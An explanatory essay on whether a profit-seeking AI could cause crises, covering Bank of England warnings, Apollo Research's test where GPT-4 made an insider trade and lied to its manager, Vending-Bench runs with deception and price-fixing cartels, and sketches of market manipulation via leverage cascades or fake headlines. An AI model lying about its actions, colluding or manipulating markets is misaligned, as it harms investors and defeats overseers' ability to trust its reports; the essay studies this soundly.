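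Musk restated his idea in February 2026, in the interview with Collison and Patel, also published as the Dwarkesh Podcast's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (2026). He said that xAI's mission was to understand the universe, and that an AI with this mission would want to see how humanity develops. Patel asked why it wouldn't find something else more interesting than humans. Musk answered that humans are more interesting than rocks, and that eliminating them would free up resources for very few extra robots. He admitted that "these things are only probabilities". He also wanted better tools for tracing errors and deception inside a model, which could help people find out what goal an AI has learned.

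In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that Musk compared humanity only with trivial alternatives such as rocks, when a maximiser would consider everything it could do with the same resources. And if the AI's goal is to find out where humanity will go, the question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

Mowshowitz also disagreed with Musk about the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Musk's account, the ship's computer, HAL, has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and keep it secret from them, so it concludes that it must deliver them dead. Musk thought the lesson was that people shouldn't make an AI lie. Mowshowitz thought the film was about an AI that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted, which is also what the AI does in Musk's hedge fund scenario.

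## What has been observed since of profit-seeking AI and false news

No AI is known to have started a war, or caused any other disaster, to raise the value of its investments. But several steps in Musk's scenario have happened separately. AI models with a profit goal have cheated and broken the law in simulations, and false reports have moved real share prices within minutes. There is much less evidence that an AI could trick an army into firing.

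### The Bank of England's warning

The closest official statement to the scenario comes from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system as a whole. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the committee considered what could happen if firms let advanced AI models trade with more autonomy. It warned that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make those events more likely. A stress event is a period when prices fall sharply or trading dries up.

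The committee expected such models to look for weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies. Borrowed money is a well-known one. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $90 million of loans, and its lenders require its own stake to stay at or above 8% of the total. If bond prices fall by 3%, the holding is worth $97 million and the fund's stake shrinks to $7 million, or 7.2%. To get back to 8%, the fund has to sell about $9.5 million of bonds. The sale pushes prices down further, which may force other funds to sell too. An AI that had already shorted the bonds could start this process by selling heavily on a day with little trading, then buy them back at a lower price.

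The AI wouldn't need to understand why this works. If developers train it by trial and error and reward it for profit, it may learn to repeat whatever it did before its most profitable days.

As in Musk's story, the AI places its bet and then causes the event that makes the bet pay, but it does so only by trading, without hacking or an army. Elsewhere in the same document, the committee warned that people could use deepfakes to worsen geopolitical tensions. It did not suggest that a trading model might do this for profit.

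All of this was hypothetical. The committee thought that autonomous AI trading models were not yet widely used. Trading firms and hedge funds that used neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI, mostly kept them within fixed rules and had a human involved. One obstacle was a shortage of good data. Crises are rare, so a model trained only on market history has few examples that show they are profitable. A language model needs fewer of those examples because it was trained on accounts of past crashes and wars.

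The position had changed only a little by the July 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Trading firms were using more autonomous AI, but mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work. The committee expected firms to rely on AI more directly if it began to beat older models in tests. To prepare, the Bank is working on Project Logos, a simulated market where central banks can watch language models act as portfolio managers.

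In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the financial firms that answered had AI agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The survey covered financial services in general, so the agents with broad autonomy were not necessarily trading.

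Bank of England officials have mostly worried about risks less deliberate than an AI setting out to cause a crisis. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reported that deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility by all reacting in the same way. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, has been more concerned about the agents' conduct. In a speech covered by Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible for the results. He was still warning of collusion in November 2026, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

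Later that month, the committee added in the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited.

### Cheating for profit in simulations

The experiment closest to Musk's subject dates from 2023, when Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of trading for an imaginary investment firm. The model could read messages, look at the market, and buy and sell shares. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. Another employee then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, which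 is trading on important information that the public doesn't have.

GPT-4 made the illegal trade about three-quarters of the time. When it reported to its manager, it usually gave another reason for the purchase, and it usually kept to that story when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. Nobody had told it to make the trade or to lie.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the test doesn't establish that GPT-4 intended to deceive anyone. The researchers had supplied the tip, the pressure and the manager, so the model may only have been continuing a story in which the obvious next step was a crime and a cover-up. The model took the tip much less often when the instructions strongly discouraged doing so.

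This is a good objection to treating the three-quarters figure as a forecast of how often an AI would break the law at work. It matters less to anyone on the other side of the trade, because if GPT-4 had been connected to a real brokerage account, the order would have gone through whether or not the model was role-playing.

Newer models have had more room to choose their own methods. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. Andon Labs published the latest results in September 2026 in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. Each model started with $500 and ran the business alone six times. The three also competed in four games with their machines at the same location.

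All three models deceived their suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a written policy of keeping quiet about duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol made the most money when playing alone, averaging $14,428, against $10,537 for Grok and $9,235 for Opus. None of the three was honest throughout, so it is impossible to tell from the balances whether dishonesty increased their profits.

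The three models did not collude, but earlier models had. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to propose fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

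Andon Labs asked the models to make a profit in all these tests, and it regards the lies and cartels as misbehaviour. The goal stayed much the same while the models' conduct varied, so a profit goal does not lead every model to the same offences. A model's training probably matters a good deal, and the competitors it faces may matter too. A model that lies to a simulated supplier might also well refuse to start a war, which is far more serious.

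El and Zou (2025) tested in *Moloch's Bargain* whether training a model to win customers would itself make the model less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from the descriptions of 1,024 electronic products on Amazon. For each product, 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two pitches and chose the one they preferred.

In the simpler of their two training methods, El and Zou kept the pitch that most customers preferred and trained the model to make it more probable. Training reduces −log π(*m* | *a*), where *a* is the product description, *m* is the winning pitch together with the model's reasoning, and π(*m* | *a*) is the probability the model gives to *m* after reading *a*. No term in the formula depends on whether the pitch is true. The second method also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of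 both pitches.

The models had explicit instructions to be truthful, and still became slightly less so. In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods, and they sound larger than they are:

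| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, simpler method | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, with customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, simpler method | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 14.0% rise is therefore about three extra misleading pitches in every 1,000. Qwen's results fit poorly with the paper's argument that success comes with dishonesty, because its misleading pitches increased by more than Llama's while its sales hardly improved. El and Zou ran similar tests with social media posts. Under the second method, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

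The experiment is decent evidence that training a model to make sales can make it less truthful even when it is instructed not to lie, but weak evidence that the effect is large or happens every time.

The economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied trading programs that can't lie, because they have no language. In a simulated market, each program has private information about an asset's value and can only choose how much to buy or sell. It keeps a running estimate of how profitable each choice has been and gradually favours the best. The researchers didn't tell the programs to cooperate or give them a way to communicate, but the programs learned to earn more than they would have in real competition.

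The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When random trading by other investors is light, a program can tell from the price whether a rival has traded aggressively. The programs learn to trade cautiously while prices look normal and aggressively after a suspicious move, which makes it unprofitable for any of them to abandon caution first. When random trading is heavy, the price carries too little information for this to work. But a program that trades aggressively and has some bad luck will rate that choice lower and stop trying it, even if it was a good one. Eventually all the programs settle on cautious trading, and each profits because the others have made the same mistake.

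This result supports the Bank's warning that collusion could emerge without a manager intending it or knowing about it. It is also a problem for the law, which usually requires evidence of an agreement between the parties. The programs are a limited model of Musk's AI because they harm only other investors and have no means of doing anything worse.

### Hacking and false news

Musk's 2017 version depends on breaking into an airline's computers, which has become more plausible. The Bank of England judged in July 2026 that the most advanced AI models were increasingly able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, on a greater scale and over several stages of an attack. The Bank was concerned with attacks on banks, but airlines also rely on software.

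There is also good evidence, including three American episodes, that false information can move markets quickly. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell by about 1% in a couple of minutes, losing roughly $136 billion in value, and recovered within minutes as the denials came in. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility.

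On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts shared a picture, almost certainly AI-generated, of an explosion near the Pentagon. One account's name made it look like part of Bloomberg News. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The local fire department confirmed that there had been no explosion. Nobody has established who made the picture or why.

The third episode was by far the largest, and it probably began as a misquotation. On 7 April 2025, as share prices fell because of President Trump's new tariffs, a Fox News interviewer asked the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett said the president would decide what the president would decide. Accounts on X turned this into a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC showed the headline on screen, and Reuters repeated it.

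The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% that morning. It jumped to a gain of as much as 3.4%, adding more than $2 trillion in about ten minutes, and lost most of that soon after the White House called the story fake. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose 9.5%.

Of the three stories, the only one with a known AI contribution had the smallest effect. The effect seems to have depended more on whether investors found the claim believable and whether a news organisation they trusted had repeated it. There is no sign that an AI chose to spread any of the stories, or that whoever started them had bet on the result.

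An AI could profit from false news without starting a war. If it shorted $500 million of an index and a fake headline made the index fall by 1%, it could make up to $5 million by buying back at the bottom. This is much less than the $175 million from the war in the earlier worked example, but a fake headline is far more likely to work, and the AI could try again. Profiting this way would still be market manipulation, the moving of prices by deception or artificial trades, which is illegal in most markets. Regulators could look for whoever placed a large bet just before the headline appeared.

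Share prices recovered after the false reports of explosions because people checked the reports. A government that received a false report of an attack would usually have time to check it too, so fake news by itself seems a poor way to start a war. The anonymous tip in Musk's scenario is more dangerous because it only has to be believed until a crew fires its missile, and a correction five minutes later would be useless.

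### The trade in two real wars

Defence shares rose after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The largest jump came four days later, after the German chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces. Shares in Rheinmetall, a German maker of tanks and ammunition, rose by about a quarter in a day. Investors were responding more to the promise of orders than to the fighting. In the United States, shares in Lockheed Martin gained about 37% over 2022, while the S&P 500 fell by 19%.

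The profit from betting against consumer companies would have depended on which ones the AI chose. Over the same year, the S&P 500's consumer discretionary companies, which sell things people can put off buying, fell by about 37%. Its consumer staples companies, which sell things like food and soap, fell by about 3%. Someone who bought $100 million of Lockheed shares at the start of the year and shorted $100 million of the discretionary group would have made about $74 million before costs. Shorting the staples group instead would have made the total gain about $40 million.

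The war didn't cause all of this. The figures include almost two months before the invasion, and rising interest rates hurt most shares in 2022. The discretionary group also includes Tesla, which fell by 65%, partly because Musk was selling his own shares to pay for Twitter. A short seller who expected an immediate collapse could have lost money, because the S&P 500 opened sharply lower on the day of the invasion but closed 1.5% higher.

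The war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 put more direct pressure on households. Oil had averaged about $68 a barrel over the previous decade, and the Bank of England reported that it stayed around $100 for several months. Petrol became more expensive and interest rates rose.

Yet share prices overall were higher by the summer than in December, led by companies connected with AI. An AI that had shorted the whole market and kept the position would probably have lost money on the short, whether or not there was a war. The overall rise doesn't show how Musk's version would have done, because consumer shares can fall while AI companies raise an index, and defence shares can move separately from both.

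The war also produced the kind of market stress that the Bank had warned about in 2025. During the most volatile period after it began, hedge funds that had borrowed heavily cut their positions, which amplified the swings in British government bonds. An AI that knew a war was coming could have bet on those forced sales without owning any defence shares.
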